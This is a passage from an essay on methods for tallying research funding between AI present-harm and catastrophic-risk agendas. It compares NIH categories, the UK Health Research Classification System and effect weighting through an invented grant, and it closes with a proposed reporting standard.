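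NIH says it does this because leaving the project out of any of the four categories would make that category's list incomplete, and because it knows of no accurate and uniform way to divide a project's costs. The invented AI grant would therefore count as $1 million for each agenda. Both figures would be correct as the amount that went to projects addressing a given harm, but wrong as shares of a budget.

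Before 2008, each of NIH's 27 institutes and centers sorted its projects according to its own mission, and their definitions didn't always match. Now a text-mining program applies one definition per category across the agency, and NIH publishes the list of projects behind each total. A patient group that doubts the diabetes total can check which projects it includes. Most AI funding totals don't come with a comparable list.

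NIH still defines one category by funder. To satisfy a government drug policy office, it includes in its "Drug Abuse" figure everything the National Institute on Drug Abuse spends and excludes everything other institutes spend, even on addiction studies.

Basic research is harder for NIH to place. Work on the blood-brain barrier could help with drug delivery, cancer and infections, but NIH counts basic research in a category only if the research is "directly and closely related" to that category. Under that rule, a study of explanations for loan applicants would count as present-harm work, while Zeiler and Fergus's study of image networks might count for neither agenda.

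NIH's totals also change when its reporting methods change. NIH (2026) revised its reporting for the 2025 financial year to reduce double counting across certain funding sources, and warned that some apparent falls in funding are not real. A count of AI safety spending over several years would need a similar warning whenever its definition of safety changed.

### Splitting an award into shares

British funders use the Health Research Classification System, which divides each award's value among categories so that the parts add up to the whole. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023) applied it to 18,023 awards worth £2.79 billion in 2022. Coders give each award up to five health categories, such as cancer or stroke, and usually one or two codes for the type of research, such as prevention or treatment development. A £10,000 award with two health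 categories and two research types becomes four lines of £2,500.

The shares come from counting codes. Nobody estimates how much of the work concerns each disease. As *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme* points out, a project with four health codes counts as 25% for each, whatever their actual relevance. Coding methods can therefore affect the shares. The Medical Research Council's *Methodology for MRC portfolio analysis* allows up to five health categories, while the automated tool that coded about half the awards in the 2022 analysis applies at most four, according to Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?*

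Splitting a grant equally among its codes credits more money to the side whose codes are more finely divided. With one code per agenda, the invented AI grant would count as $500,000 for each side. But if the codebook had separate codes for gender discrimination and unfair hiring, the grant could get two present-harm codes and one for biological weapons. About $667,000 would then count as present-harm work and $333,000 as catastrophic-risk work, even though the team spends three times as much on the weapons tests.

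The British system's two separate sets of codes would be useful for classifying AI research. They let the Medical Research Council report that 60–70% of its awards are for discovery science, which a list of diseases alone wouldn't show. "Interpretability" and "evaluation" describe types of research, while "discrimination" and "loss of control" describe harms. A codebook that recorded both wouldn't have to treat all interpretability research as safety research.

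The UK analysis also deals with two problems that affect AI funding totals. When several organisations fund one project, it counts only each organisation's own contribution. It spreads most awards over their duration, so a 12-month award of £12,000 that starts in October counts as £3,000 in that calendar year. Under the same rule, Coefficient Giving's multi-year commitments would add much less to the total for the year they were made.

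Some awards are classed as "Generic Health Relevance", which covers research that applies to all diseases or to health in general. In 2022 this was the largest category, with £691.5 million, or 24.8% of the money, compared with £469.3 million for cancer. According to Dimensions, many grants are put there because they fit nowhere else. A shared class in an AI count could also mix work that clearly helps both agendas with work that coders couldn't place. The two kinds of work need separate labels, since only the clearly shared work belongs in the calculation of a tipping share.

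### One grant, eight answers

The table shows what the invented grant adds to each agenda under these methods. The last row uses another OECD rule, which lets donors enter up to ten codes, besides the markers, for the sectors a project supports, with percentages that must total 100. In that row, the percentages are based on the direct costs of the two sets of tests.

| Method | Present-harm | Catastrophic-risk | Both together |
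|---|---|---|---|
| Rio markers, score of 1 or 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 after subtracting the overlap |
| Rio markers, score of 2 only | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rio markers, with a score of 1 counted at 40% | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| NIH categories | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Not meant for adding |
| UK system, one code per agenda | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
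| UK system, two present-harm codes and one catastrophic-risk code | $667,000 | $333,000 | $1,000,000 |
| UK system, generic code only | $0 | $0 | $0, with $1,000,000 in the generic class |
| Percentages based on direct costs | $250,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |

Given the team's budget, some of these figures cannot be what the work cost. Present-harm work cost between $100,000 and $700,000, and catastrophic-risk work between $300,000 and $900,000, depending on how the joint cost is credited. Only the three rows that divide the whole grant between the agendas stay within both ranges, and even among those, the agenda that received more varies.

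NIH's method is better for finding all the work relevant to a harm, and the UK's is better for dividing a fixed budget. Someone who wants to know which agenda is larger could use either, but should check whether the answer depends on the method.

### Weighting by likely effect

None of these systems measures how much good the work does. Gavin Leech took a step towards that in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He argued that universities do so much research on neighbouring topics, such as transparency, bias and robustness, that their contribution is large even after a heavy discount for limited relevance. He multiplied the amount of research on each topic by a relevance weight between 0 and 1, then added up the results.

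The argument works well if the amount is so large that any reasonable discount leaves a lot, but it is weaker if the discount itself is in dispute. A 98% discount on $1 billion of university research would leave $20 million and a 99.9% discount only $1 million, and few people could say confidently which discount is closer to the truth.

Weights for likely effect also don't have to add up to one, since a project can help a lot with both harms or with neither. Suppose one person gives the invented grant a weight of 0.6 for catastrophic risk and 0.1 for present harm, because she thinks models will soon make pathogens much easier to produce. Another gives it 0.05 for catastrophic risk and the same 0.1 for present harm, because he thinks a model adds little to what a trained biologist already knows. Both count $100,000 toward the present-harm agenda, but she counts $600,000 toward the catastrophic-risk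 agenda and he counts $50,000. Their totals would differ mainly because they disagree about how much models help people produce pathogens.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a less numerical method in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Researchers answer a set of questions about how their work might reduce existential risk and whether it would also make AI more capable. The effect on capabilities matters because a method could make today's systems safer but still increase existential risk by speeding up AI development. Other people can dispute the reasoning in written answers, which a weight of 0.6 doesn't show. But because the researchers are describing their own work, their answers may have the same bias as donors' Rio markers.

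Outside judges might be less biased, but the 2026 conference tracker found language models poor at judging relevance to existential risk. The tracker did score each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addressed safety. This is easier to judge because the evidence is mostly in the text, whereas a paper's effect on existential risk depends on what future AI systems will be like. A more capable model might make better forecasts, but that would be hard to show while people disagree about the right answers.

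Effect weights are therefore most useful for testing a conclusion. If one agenda stays ahead under both her weights and his, the disagreement about pathogens doesn't matter to the comparison.

### Asking about harms instead of sides

Coders can avoid making forecasts or assigning work to a side by asking narrower questions about each text. Silva and Oduro's codebook put most research on social bias under ethics, so finding that safety papers seldom discuss racism would have proved little. They therefore added three measures intended not to depend on the label: how often safety papers engage with race at all, which vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear.

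Of 254 papers that focused on race, 245 had abstracts that described the racial harm only in the language of ethics. Three used the language of safety, alone or with that of ethics, and six used neither. The pattern held even for papers about harm from safety measures, such as those showing that attempts to filter out toxic language can hurt speakers of African American English. A strict split between ethics and safety would hide that these papers are about a failure of safety work.

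The measures still depend partly on the labels. Someone has to decide which papers are about safety before counting how many of them mention race. Silva and Oduro also coded race only in papers that their first round had classed as safety or ethics. A study of skin cancer detection on dark skin could have been classed as reliability, and then none of the three measures would have included it.

They also asked whether an abstract mentions any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. They found such a mention in 11.3% of safety papers and 77.8% of ethics papers. Within safety, the share ranged from 2% for interpretability to 46% for auditing and third-party evaluation, though the latter group had only 13 papers. Across both fields, 3,532 of the 6,408 papers (55%) mention such harm. A count of ethics papers alone would miss the 246 that are safety papers.

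This question can't compare the agendas fairly, because it doesn't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A more balanced codebook would ask whether the abstract mentions a harm that AI already causes and, separately, whether it mentions a very large harm from advanced AI. Papers that mention both would form a shared class, and nobody would have to decide which harm mattered more to the researchers.

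Coders may also find narrow questions easier. Silva and Oduro's two language models agreed with a kappa of 0.70 on whether an abstract mentions harm to people and 0.91 on whether it names Black communities, compared with 0.46 on the motivation gate.

But Silva and Oduro acknowledge that naming a community in an abstract shows how researchers present their work, "not ... who it ultimately affects". Their coding also missed some abstracts that implied a community without naming it, for example by mentioning "dark-skinned patients". An interpretability method could later help thousands of loan applicants even if its abstract mentions nobody, and a method whose abstract mentions both kinds of harm might not work. Reading the full paper would help with missing details, but it wouldn't show what people later did with the results.

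The kind of evidence in a paper is harder to change for appearances than its stated motive, because a study of real users can take a year and a sentence about harm can be added in a minute. Silva and Oduro found that 9.8% of ethics papers used data from participants and 4.8% drew on deployed systems, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% of safety papers. This shows that safety research seldom examines how AI affects people in practice. But judging papers' general quality by their kind of evidence would be unfair, because researchers can't collect data on the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

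### Power and false precision

A separate class for shared work could hide who sets priorities. If a foundation worried about extinction funds most interpretability research, and all of that research is counted as shared, a comparison of the two agendas won't show the foundation's influence. Critics of the funding networks around AI safety would have good reason to object.

Recording the funder separately would answer much of this. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration breaks down each health category, including the generic one, by type of funder, so readers can see who pays for generic research. UK Research and Innovation, the national public funder, supplied £367.7 million of the £691.5 million for generic research, and charities supplied £205.1 million. For cancer, charities supplied 68.5% of the money. An AI count could publish the same breakdown and also record who chose the projects.

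Funders could also abuse the shared class. A funder that wanted to seem less concerned with extinction could call its weapons tests "shared" because someone might reuse the software for bias tests. The codebook should count work as shared only if it has a specific use against each kind of harm, and someone other than the funder should apply the codebook.

Percentages can also make guesses sound like measurements. Once a guess that 37% of a grant went to present harms is in a spreadsheet, people will add it to other guesses. In the UK system, for example, a reader who sees that 25% of an award went to stroke research would naturally assume that somebody had estimated it.

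Exclusive coding still involves a guess, however, because it assigns 100% of a grant to one side and nothing to the other. For shared work, that is usually less accurate than an equal split. An equal split is at least easy to reproduce, and publishing the rule can keep readers from mistaking it for a measurement. Over thousands of awards, some of its errors should cancel out, unless most evaluation grants lean towards the same agenda, as they might if one foundation pays for most of them.

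The objection is a good reason not to publish a single split, but a range avoids most of the problem. For the invented grant, a range of $100,000 to $700,000 is less satisfying than a single figure of $500,000, but the team's accounts support the range.

### A short reporting standard

Anyone who publishes a count of work on the two agendas could follow four rules:

1. Publish the codebook, including its rules for borderline cases and the label given to every item. If the rules change, recalculate earlier years.
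2. Put shared work in its own class, apart from items that serve neither agenda and items that nobody has assessed. List the funders of each class.
3. Give each side's total with none of the shared work and with all of it, and state the tipping share.
4. Report how well coders agree on borderline items as well as on the whole collection.

The last rule is necessary because agreement on easy cases can hide disagreement on hard ones. In the first round, Silva and Oduro's two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. The sample included 30 papers on which they disagreed, and the human reviewer agreed with the study's main model on only 12 of them.

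Disagreement about borderline items changes how much work is in the shared class, so it can also change the tipping share. Suppose two coders sort the same $24 million of invented grants.

| | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Present-harm only | $10 million | $12 million |
| Catastrophic-risk only | $8 million | $9 million |
| Shared | $6 million | $3 million |
| Range for present-harm work | $10–16 million | $12–15 million |
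| Range for catastrophic-risk work | $8–14 million | $9–12 million |
| Tipping share | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Catastrophic-risk work leads under the first coder's labels if it gets more than two thirds of the shared money, but it can only tie under the second coder's labels, even with all of that money. A report should give both results and list the grants on which the coders disagreed, because giving only one would make the outcome look more certain than it is.
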